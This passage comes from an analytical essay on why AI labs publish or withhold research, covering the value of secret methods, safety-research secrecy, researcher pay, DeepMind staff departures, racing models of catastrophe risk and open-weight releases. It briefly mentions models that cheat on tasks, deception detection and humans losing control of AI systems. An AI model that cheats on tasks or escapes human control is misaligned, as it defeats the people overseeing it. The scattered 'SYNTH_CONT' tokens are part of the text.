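| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only between models from the same company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had the same loss, so the improvement must have come after pretraining. GPT-4.5, the best model in the MIT data, scored lower than o1, which Mertens and colleagues excluded. When they added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these gains don't come from better methods alone.

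Kaplan's claim also concerns the compute in a single training run, and a lab uses much more to discover its methods. He calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems and compute means the compute for experiments. In this model, doubling that compute alone would speed up progress by about 37%. Better algorithms can therefore be the direct cause of most gains while compute is a large part of why the lab has those algorithms.

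Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, each developer's advantage is the same at every scale. If a method's benefit grows with compute, the regression will count part of that benefit as a higher return to compute and understate the method's contribution.

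Neither account measures v directly. Kaplan's algorithmic progress includes methods that everyone knows, which give nobody an advantage. Mertens and colleagues separate shared progress from each developer's own, but they estimate one fixed advantage per developer over two and a half years. A secret that lasts for six months would fall mostly into the remainder specific to each model. This remainder accounts for 47% of the variation across all 809 models, the largest of their four parts. It also contains luck, specialisation and measurement error, so it can't serve as an estimate of the effect of short-lived secrets, but it is large enough that their effect could be substantial.

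Some of what labs keep secret may be data rather than methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The test covered only pretraining, at no more than 10¹⁹ operations, and used public material, so it is weak evidence of what any lab is hiding. If the pattern also holds for frontier models, a lab could publish many of its methods and protect most of its advantage by withholding the data. DeepSeek did roughly this when it published its GRPO technique but not the dataset.

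Spending on compute gives a rough idea of the sums involved. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A method that saves 1% of that is worth about $33 million a month, compared with less than $400,000 a month in 2023, when the company spent $433 million in the whole year. The saving isn't the same as v, because Anthropic would keep it after publishing. But if rivals had the method too, competition might force all the companies to pass the saving on to customers or spend it on better models. Most of Anthropic's advantage would then disappear, and v would be close to the saving.

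With v at $33 million and B still at $60 million, a company would publish only if it expected the secret to last less than two months. The benefits of publishing would have had to grow about 90-fold since 2023 to keep pace with the value of a 1% saving, and a paper's effect on reputation is unlikely to have grown that much. Higher spending alone may therefore explain why labs have become more secretive about efficiency since 2023, even if their attitudes to openness haven't changed. It does not explain the earlier fall in industry's share of conference papers.

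Labs do sometimes give up a valuable secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation for revealing the training compute of the company's models. He acknowledged that labs normally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons and that disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but he thought the issue had become important enough to justify it. Several American laws use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for regulating a model, and Anthropic wants a lower one. The benefit of publishing can therefore include influence over policy. Anthropic still gave away much less than it would have by publishing a method, because rivals learned how little compute it needs but not how it manages with so little.

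### Safety research

A company probably loses less by sharing safety research than by sharing other research. A better way to detect deception in a model may improve the product, but it is less likely to win customers than a cheaper or more capable model, so v is lower. B may also be higher. A serious accident at one lab could damage trust in all of them or bring stricter rules for everyone, so a lab benefits when its rivals take the same precautions.

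Even so, labs keep some of their safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists possible reasons, several of which amount to a higher v. A company may want to sell itself to corporate customers as the only safe lab. Safer models are often more useful, for example if they no longer cheat on tasks. A lab that already has good safety methods would have a head start if the law began to require them.

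Other factors lower B and can make it negative. A paper about an unsolved danger draws attention to a problem in the company's own products. If a lab publishes a technique that works but is too expensive to use, critics can ask why it doesn't use it. Details of how to get around a model's safeguards would help people misuse it, which the essay treats as a legitimate reason for secrecy. According to the essay, more ordinary causes, such as the time it takes to write a good paper, probably explain most unpublished safety work.

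A company can also cite the risk of misuse when it mainly wants to keep an advantage, and outsiders have trouble telling the difference because much safety research also makes models more capable. The best-known example is training on human feedback, which researchers developed to make models behave as intended and which then made chatbots a successful product. When safety work has that much commercial value, keeping it secret is worth as much to the company as keeping any other method secret, and there is no longer a reason to expect the company to share it.

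The evidence on how much safety research AI labs withhold is mostly anecdotal. The essay expresses confidence that labs withhold some, but much less confidence about why, and describes parts of itself as speculative. It relies on public remarks and on conversations with a handful of current and former staff, who disagree. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI did publish most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance when he wanted to publish on such risks.

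French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort against practical problems such as hate speech, abuse and bioweapons, while Gao was describing a smaller body of more theoretical work. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said it was much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution, which is easier to explain by embarrassment than by competition. A senior researcher at Anthropic said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although not everything came out. Another said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort.

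Self-driving cars provide somewhat better evidence. In a 2025 interview study described in the essay, Sandhaus and colleagues asked why companies were reluctant to share crash data. Their interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive asset. Safety is much more closely tied to the product in that industry, because a company must show that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road. AI labs don't face that requirement, so their motive for withholding safety knowledge is probably weaker now and would become stronger if regulators introduced a similar requirement.

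Labs can also share safety findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing privately avoids public embarrassment and gives less help to people who would misuse the findings. Judging by what is public, the agreement doesn't cover methods for dealing with those dangers, and it doesn't help researchers outside the companies.

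The clearest documented case of commercial secrecy limiting safety information comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a possible route to systems that humans can't control. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, describing it as confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers know about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them and to say whether they affected its findings.

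A month later, Kaplan published scores from automated tests of misbehaviour in four recent Claude models. The larger models behaved somewhat better, which supported his argument against limiting pretraining alone, though he called this evidence preliminary. A rival could not use these scores to build a better model, whereas the evidence about Anthropic's research process might have helped it do so.

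## Whether researchers can make their employers publish

Publishing benefits a company partly by helping it hire. If good researchers insist on publishing and can easily find another job, a company may have to let them publish even when secrecy would be better for its products.

### How publishing becomes part of pay

Employers usually can't see what a researcher has done inside another company. A paper lets them judge the work, so a researcher who publishes can expect better offers later. Many researchers also want recognition from their peers or want others to use their results. They may therefore accept a lower salary in return for the right to publish. A company that withdraws this right must raise salaries or expect some researchers to leave.

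In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept less money for this freedom. He compared different job offers made to the same person. Comparing salaries between people would mislead, because companies that allow publishing may attract more capable people, who earn more everywhere. The main sample was 164 offers to 66 biologists finishing their first postdoctoral jobs, according to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture slides. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing and whether the recruit could continue existing research.

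Across the whole sample, employers that were more open to science seemed to pay more. When Stern compared offers to the same person, they paid less, and this remained true when he left out academic jobs. Williams gives the reasoning as an equation for the wage:

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here γ is the scientist's ability and β₀ is what each unit of ability earns for a firm. S is 1 if the firm is open to science and 0 if it isn't. Openness may make a scientist more productive, by β per unit of ability, and the scientist receives a share φ of that gain. α is the value scientists place on openness. An open firm pays less only if α is greater than φβ, so if scientists share in a productivity gain, the discount Stern found understates how much they value openness. The discount also grows with ability, because the model assumes that more able scientists value openness more.

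The sample was small and came from one field. The method also assumes that all the offers were equally serious and that employers that allowed publishing did not differ from the others in some other way that affected pay. These employers also tended to let recruits continue their own research, so part of the discount may reflect that freedom. And some scientists may have accepted less because they expected papers to raise their later salaries. Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence* that such scientists may ask for more money later or leave, so an employer gains less from them.

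Researchers differ in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Almost no salary would persuade some of them to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs would do so without extra pay. Candidates who trained at top institutions or thought themselves very able wanted more money to give it up. *The Price of Silence*, their survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that those who valued papers mainly because they help in the job market wanted less compensation for not publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge.

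A secretive company can therefore hire people who don't mind secrecy, although it may have to accept less able staff on average. It also has a favourable pool to choose from, since *A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about the norms of science than those who preferred academia, and more about salary and access to resources. For an AI researcher, the main resource is compute. These surveys record what people said they would do, and none covers pay as high as AI labs now offer.

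### Apple's change in 2016

Apple began to publish AI research because secrecy was making it hard to recruit. In the Bloomberg article *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said, "The really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment". Trevor Darrell, who ran a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, worried that Apple would also put off promising graduate students.

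In December 2016 Russ Salakhutdinov, Apple's director of AI research, announced at a major conference that the company would start publishing. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that he said the goal was to attract and retain talent. The first paper, on learning from simulated images, came out the same month. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) reports that Apple's researchers had submitted it on 15 November, so the company had changed its mind before the announcement. Apple added a research blog in July 2017, but an observer told BuzzFeed News that year, for *Apple is the NSA of AI*, that the company was still less involved in academic AI than its peers.

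Apple's change shows that pressure from recruits can sway even a very secretive company, but Apple gave up little, because it made its money from devices and could choose which papers to release. Its competitors for staff also published freely in 2016, so a candidate who wanted to publish had plenty of other offers. That is less true now that several of the best-paying labs restrict publication. A researcher can't credibly threaten to leave for a more open lab if the alternatives are just as closed.

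### Departures from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, tightened its publication rules, and over roughly the same period became worse at attracting and keeping researchers. In August 2026 Nolan published figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026.

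This ratio divides arrivals by departures, so it can fall because more people leave or because the company hires fewer. A ratio of two still means the workforce is growing. The ratio depends heavily on how fast a company expands. If a company starts the year with 100 researchers, loses 10 and ends with 127, it has hired 37, or 3.7 for each departure. If it loses 10 and ends with 252, it has hired 162, a ratio of 16.2. The last column of the table applies this calculation to Zeki's growth figures.

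| Company | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Ratio if 10% of staff left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 3.7 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given | – |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 10.7 |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16.2 |

Differences in growth could therefore explain much of the gap between DeepMind and Anthropic. The gap is wider than growth alone would produce, so DeepMind probably also lost a larger share of its staff, although the growth rates are averages over several years. The comparison also uses a full year for DeepMind's rivals but only one quarter for DeepMind, which had not ended when Zeki compiled the data.

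Zeki's other measure is DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. This share can fall simply because competitors open offices in the region. For both measures, Zeki gives too few figures between the start and end dates to show whether the decline began before or after the new publication rules.

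Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the two changes coincided, and his researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, none of which is an obvious choice for someone who wants to publish capability research. Anthropic published far fewer papers on generative AI than Google by Strauss and colleagues' count, though Anthropic was much smaller and the count doesn't separate capability research from other work. Still, Anthropic's stated commitment is to publishing safety research, and it redacted parts of METR's assessment that might have helped competitors. A safety researcher might gain some freedom to publish by moving there, but someone working on training methods probably would not.

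The publication rules may still have contributed to the departures. Suppose a researcher accepted lower pay to stay at DeepMind because it let her publish. Once DeepMind stops letting her publish, she loses that reason to turn down a better-paid job at an equally secretive lab. If she takes the job, we can infer which lab she prefers when both are closed, but little about why she had stayed at DeepMind before.

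The staff interviewed for Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) mostly gave other reasons for the departures: aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, and a safety researcher resigned over the contract. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on military use, which may have attracted people who objected to Google's contract. Lack of compute is a less likely reason, since DeepMind could still use Google's.

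Some of these reasons overlap with publishing. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The new rules were part of the same change, so their separate effect on departures is hard to measure. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but only 15.6% of those who joined. That gap could reflect the rules on "strategic" papers, which applied to generative AI, but rivals also compete hardest for people in that field. Nolan calls this a net loss, but if DeepMind hired two people for each departure over the year, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

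Google responded to the departures with large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, but it doesn't appear to have loosened its publication rules. Paying more rather than publishing more can be sensible. A method that saves 1% of Anthropic's recent compute spending is worth nearly $400 million a year. The companies in Zeki's data average about 2,100 researchers and engineers each. If a company of that size always had one secret worth that much, it could pay each of them an extra $190,000 a year to accept secrecy and still break even. It would need to pay less in total if many of them didn't care about publishing.

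The pressure may also fade. If the people who most want to publish leave and the company replaces them with people who knew the rules when they joined, fewer staff will object to the next restriction.

New restrictions on publishing at Meta upset Yann LeCun, one of the field's best-known researchers, who co-founded its research lab, FAIR, in 2013. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had added a further review before FAIR could publish. In September 2025 LeCun told colleagues that perhaps he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist. Meta denied having prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. In November LeCun told staff he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). That company, AMI Labs, plans to publish papers and release some of its technology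 as open source, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). LeCun also had long-standing doubts about generative AI, on which Meta was concentrating, so the review was probably not his only reason for leaving.

### Noncompete clauses

A researcher's threat to leave is weaker if a contract delays the next job. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some DeepMind staff from joining competitors for months after they quit. Some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid leave. One former employee said few employers want to sign someone who can't start for a year. Google said its contracts were in line with the market and that it used the clauses selectively.

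British law allows noncompetes if they are reasonable, but California does not enforce them. In 2023 it extended its ban to agreements made elsewhere. Noncompetes therefore matter most for DeepMind's staff in London, some of whom considered moving to California to escape them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, and two of his London colleagues still left for Anthropic in 2026.

Noncompetes reduce the pressure to publish, and they also make secrecy more valuable by helping secrets last longer. Researchers take what they know to their next employer, which can end a secret early. A year's delay is twice as long as DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers, so much of that knowledge may be out of date by the time a researcher starts work at a rival.

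### Labs that cannot match frontier pay

A lab with little compute can offer researchers less money and fewer chips, but it can let them publish at no cash cost. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has described openness as a way to attract staff. If Sauermann and Roach's results apply to AI, the freedom to publish will tend to attract abler researchers. A frontier lab has less need to offer it because it can compete with salary, shares and compute.

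Offering freedom to publish has drawbacks for the lab. Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who wanted much more pay to give up publishing also wanted more pay from employers that allowed it, so freedom to publish may not make up for low pay. Richer labs can also use papers to find people to recruit. According to Zeki, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind. And some researchers would rather have enough compute to get an important result than be free to publish right away.

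Stern's method could test whether the mechanism is stronger at compute-poor labs. An economist would need to find AI researchers with offers from both kinds of lab and record the salary, shares, compute per researcher and publication rules in each offer. If freedom to publish matters more at compute-poor labs, the ones that allow it should be able to hire at lower pay than equally poor labs that don't, and this pay gap should be larger than the one among frontier labs. Data on departures could also help. If publication rules drive people away, then after a lab tightens its rules, researchers with many papers should leave sooner than colleagues in the same field with similar pay and few papers. Zeki's published figures don't include these comparisons.

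### Paying for open research elsewhere

Funders can strengthen researchers' position by creating good jobs where they are allowed to publish. Andy Konwinski, a billionaire co-founder of the software company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity, is trying to persuade academics to publish openly instead of joining large technology companies. The Information reported in June 2026 that he was reacting to frontier companies' decision to publish less.

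One economic argument for supporting such work in universities comes from a model by Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), which Williams describes. In the model, scientists value choosing their own projects, and companies must pay them extra to give that up. Universities can therefore do early research more cheaply, while companies are better at directing the later steps towards a product. The more valuable the final product, the earlier companies should take over. AI products have become extremely valuable, so a funder who wants to keep researchers in universities has to compete with companies at an earlier stage of research than before, and may also have to pay for compute.

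Better jobs outside the companies would make researchers' threats to leave more credible. But the researchers most likely to take those jobs are the ones who care most about publishing, and their departure would leave fewer people inside the companies to press for it. Funding such jobs could therefore increase open research overall while the companies published less.

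## How competition pushes towards both secrecy and openness

AI labs compete for customers and researchers. The more rivals a lab has, the sooner one of them is likely to find a method the lab is hiding, which makes secrecy less worthwhile. But strong competition can also make a small lead more valuable, which gives the lab more reason to hide its methods.

### The number of rivals

If a secret method is worth v a month and rivals rediscover it at a combined rate of k a month, its expected total value is v/k. Suppose each rival would independently rediscover it at a rate of 1/24 a month. With three rivals, k is 3/24, so the secret lasts 8 months on average. With six, it lasts 4 months. If v stays at $10 million, the secret's value falls from $80 million to $40 million, and a company that could gain $60 million by publishing would publish the method instead of keeping it secret.

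Going from three rivals to six makes the secret less valuable unless v at least doubles. If v rose to $15 million, the company facing six rivals would do equally well by publishing or keeping the secret, and at $20 million the secret would be worth as much as it was against three. Extra rivals could raise or lower v. If customers quickly switch to whichever model is best, a small lead wins more business when there are more rivals to take it from. But more rivals also mean lower prices and a smaller market share for each company, so a technique that saves money on every query saves less in total.

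Assuming that rivals make discoveries independently probably exaggerates how much each additional rival shortens the time a method stays secret. Labs read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, so six rivals may all find a method at about the same time or all miss it. A new lab with few chips is also likely to rediscover methods more slowly than an established one.

The calculation also assumes that the first rediscovery ends the company's whole advantage. That is right if the rival publishes the method, but if the rival keeps it secret, the company keeps its advantage over the rivals that still lack it. The table shows how much this matters if v is $10 million and comes in equal parts from each rival that lacks the method.

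| Which rivals publish the method after rediscovering it | Value of the secret against three rivals ($ million) | Against six rivals ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 80 | 40 |
| One of them | 160 | 140 |
| None of them | 240 | 240 |

If no rival publishes, a lab's lead over each one lasts 24 months on average, however many there are. In practice, price competition may remove much of the advantage once even one rival has caught up, so the truth probably lies between the top and bottom rows. Still, the number of rivals matters less when they are all secretive, as the large American labs now mostly are. A lab that publishes also gives its rivals less reason to be secretive, because it shortens the time their secrets last.

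*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs competing for a commercial prize of fixed size. In this model, an extra month of lead is worth more when the race is closer, but less when there are more competitors. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by e^κ, which is about 1.08 because Gan sets κ at 0.075. One more month of lead then adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of winning for a lab that is level with two rivals, but only 0.8 points for a lab already three years ahead of them. For a lab level with five rivals, it adds 1.1 points. Gan did not estimate κ from market data, so only the direction of these effects is informative.

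### Leaders and followers

By the same formula, a lab three years behind two rivals that are level with each other gains only 0.2 points from an extra month, about a seventh as much as a lab that is level with them, so it has little to lose by giving away a month's progress. The leader may also already have its best methods. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, makes this point about Chinese labs that publish detailed reports. The closed labs can read the reports too, but they are some months ahead and so usually gain less from them. The greater risk for a follower is that another follower will use its techniques to overtake it.

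Followers can also take business from the leader by releasing weights. Any cloud company can then host the model, and competition between hosts keeps the price low. Björkegren cites two papers that found open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones. *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much as Grok 4.6, a closed model released on the same day, although both ranked in the top tier.

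Lower prices hurt the leader, but they don't necessarily help the follower, which also loses revenue. A company gains most from cheap models if it sells something that people use with them. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia supports open models partly because it benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks most parties to the debate have taken the position that suits their business. He attributes OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition to open models to the threat to their valuations, though he accepts that some security arguments are valid.

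A follower also has more to gain from persuading developers to build on its model, because many of them already use the leader's.

A company can attract customers and developers by releasing model weights, which they can run, but most of them have no use for a training method. A published method would be more useful to rival labs, which the company least wants to help. Competition from followers is therefore more likely to lead to open weights than to published methods.

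To see whether investors treat open-weight and closed model releases differently, Björkegren measured American bond yields around 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases from late 2022 to 2025. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, long-term government yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about as much for open ones. The model's performance made no meaningful difference, nor did whether the developer was Chinese among open releases.

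Investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, for example in who collects the profits. But this interpretation holds only if release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds, and in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the existing trend. If open releases hurt closed rivals, the shares of American technology firms closely tied to AI should also fall. Björkegren found some sign of this, but the data were too noisy for a firm conclusion. He also classified releases only by whether the weights were open, so his results can't show how investors react to published methods.

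### Why labs withhold methods that all of them could use

Labs may withhold their methods even if all of them would be better off sharing. Suppose two labs each discover one method a quarter. Publishing a method costs the discoverer $40 million in lost advantage and is worth $70 million to the other lab. If both publish, each gains $30 million. But if only one publishes, it loses $40 million and the other gains $70 million. Each lab does better by withholding whatever the other does, so neither publishes and neither gains anything.

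Repeated dealings can change this. Suppose each lab publishes only as long as the other does, and a lab that withholds a method gains an extra $40 million this quarter but gives up $30 million in every later quarter. Continuing to publish is at least as profitable if a dollar expected next quarter is worth at least 57 cents today (40/70 of a dollar), allowing for the chance that the exchange ends before then. Two labs that expect to compete for years would easily meet this condition.

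In practice, a lab can't easily tell what its rivals have withheld. If a lab could hide its withholding for a year, δ would have to be at least 0.87. A public paper also reaches every lab, including those that give nothing back, so a lab that stops publishing to punish one rival also punishes all the others. Private exchanges avoid this problem. Public sharing is easier to sustain when everyone can see who contributes, as they could with the steam engines of Cornish mines in the nineteenth century. It is harder to sustain if labs expect the race to end soon with one large winner, because they have few future exchanges to lose.

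Lambert describes something close to reciprocity among Chinese AI companies. He cites two estimates that developers use about 80% of their compute for research and development and the rest for the final model. Labs that learn from each other's reports can skip some of their own experiments. If a lab cut its research compute by a quarter this way, its total compute use would fall by a fifth.

This sharing has limits. Lambert notes that companies often build better versions of open-source tools for internal use. He also says nobody has published a complete recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks at a time. Most of the largest open-weight models have this design, so even the companies that share most seem to withhold one of the most useful parts of their training methods.

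### What would happen if every lab published at once

Gan mainly studies how fast competing labs develop AI, and one of his results covers the case where they all publish their capability research immediately. He models a future "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab devotes a constant share of its compute to capability research and a fixed 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months, and research gets faster as models improve. The monthly risk of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of an AI system, rises with the models' capability and the speed of progress. Safety research lowers this risk, and its results accumulate, so a slower takeoff gives labs time to produce more of them. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's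 prospects.

Each lab tries to maximise

U = e⁻ᴴ × e⁻ʳᵀ × (Πp + B)

Here H is the cumulative hazard from all the labs over the period, so e⁻ᴴ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is its monthly discount rate. Π is the value of the commercial prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it.

Slowing down by a month lowers H, but it delays the payoff and gives rivals a better chance of the prize. If a single rule set the same pace for all the labs, they would accept another month of delay as long as it lowered H by at least r. A lab racing against others demands a reduction of at least

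Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because each lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard that its research adds. The second term comes from the contest for the prize.

In Gan's main example, N is 3, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, so a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers H by at least about 0.083. A reduction that size would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the delay for a reduction in H one thirty-third as large.

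| Arrangement | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan finds that if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, the labs slow to the pace in the last row without needing a rule. They all build on the same body of knowledge, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. Each lab's research also brings every lab's finish closer and adds to the hazard they share. If one lab speeds up, it changes both the timing and the hazard by 1/N as much as if all the labs did, so it faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

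The numbers are much less reliable than the reasoning. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. No value of κ produces that split if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The result also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. If it made none, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

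Gan also assumes that research has no downside beyond its effects on timing and risk. But a lab could use the same compute to serve paying customers. If its rivals published everything, a lab would be tempted to leave the research to them, and the industry might then do even less research than it would under a common rule.

In this model too, competition can either raise or lower research shares. Adding a third lab raises each lab's research share from 11% to 50%, and adding a fourth raises it to the maximum of 95%. But Gan holds the industry's total hazard constant here, so each lab is responsible for less of it as more labs enter. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as the number of labs grows, although total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

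Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of his ideal because labs would publish late, keep some research private and also inform foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Google DeepMind's reported embargo lasts six months. With κ at 0.075, a head start of that length raises a lab's chance of winning against two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 44%, which would give the labs a reason to race again.

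The model covers the effects of full publication but not whether labs would choose it. The contest formula suggests that no lab would want to publish first. If one of three evenly matched labs published findings that moved each rival forward by a month, its chance of winning would fall from 33.3% to 31.7%, and it would get nothing in return.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but worried that sharing code and science would narrow the gap between labs by the time they were close to very advanced AI. A lab with a long lead can pause, or adopt safety measures that make its system less capable, and still finish first. With a shorter lead, it may lose if it does either. Bostrom viewed openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals more favourably.

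The two arguments are compatible because they concern different degrees of openness. Gan describes labs that can't do any private research and so have no lead to compete for, while Bostrom describes labs that share enough to catch up with each other but can still pull ahead at the end. Gan's formula supports Bostrom's concern, since an extra month is worth about twice as much to a lab that is level with its rivals as to one that is three years ahead. Partial publication could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if full publication would end it.

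### Four companies that released weights

Since DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, Baidu, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have all released the weights of large models, and none of them is short of money. These releases show that competition has produced openness about model weights.

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had kept its best models closed, and its chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, Baidu announced that it would open its next generation of models. Li said DeepSeek had shown that opening the best models could help them spread. In June Baidu released the weights of ten ERNIE 4.5 models, the largest with 424 billion parameters. It also published tools for adapting them and a technical report on their architecture and training, but not the training data. Of the four companies,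 Baidu came closest to publishing its methods, but it launched its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, as a closed model that November.

Shortly after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source, but that changing this was not its top priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but disclosed little about how it had trained them. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, without releasing the weights. A leading lab can thus compete for customers who want to run models themselves while keeping its best model closed.

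Meta became more open about its models, then more closed. In February 2023 it shared code and training details for the first Llama model and offered the weights to approved researchers. Somebody leaked the weights a week later, and in July Meta let anyone download Llama 2's weights. In 2024 it described how it trained Llama 3 in a long paper. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and then moved to closed models with its Muse family.

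In October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. The reversal that Chen (2026) describes in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* applied only to the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) covers safety testing, hardware and faster code for running the model, but does not describe how Meta trained it. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta also kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

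The model Meta was giving away, Muse Spark Open, was well behind the frontier. It scored 28% on Amazon's internal test of software engineering, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5. Meta may also have had political reasons. Lv reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that US restrictions on data use and model training put American labs at a disadvantage, and that banning foreign open models would not solve the problem.

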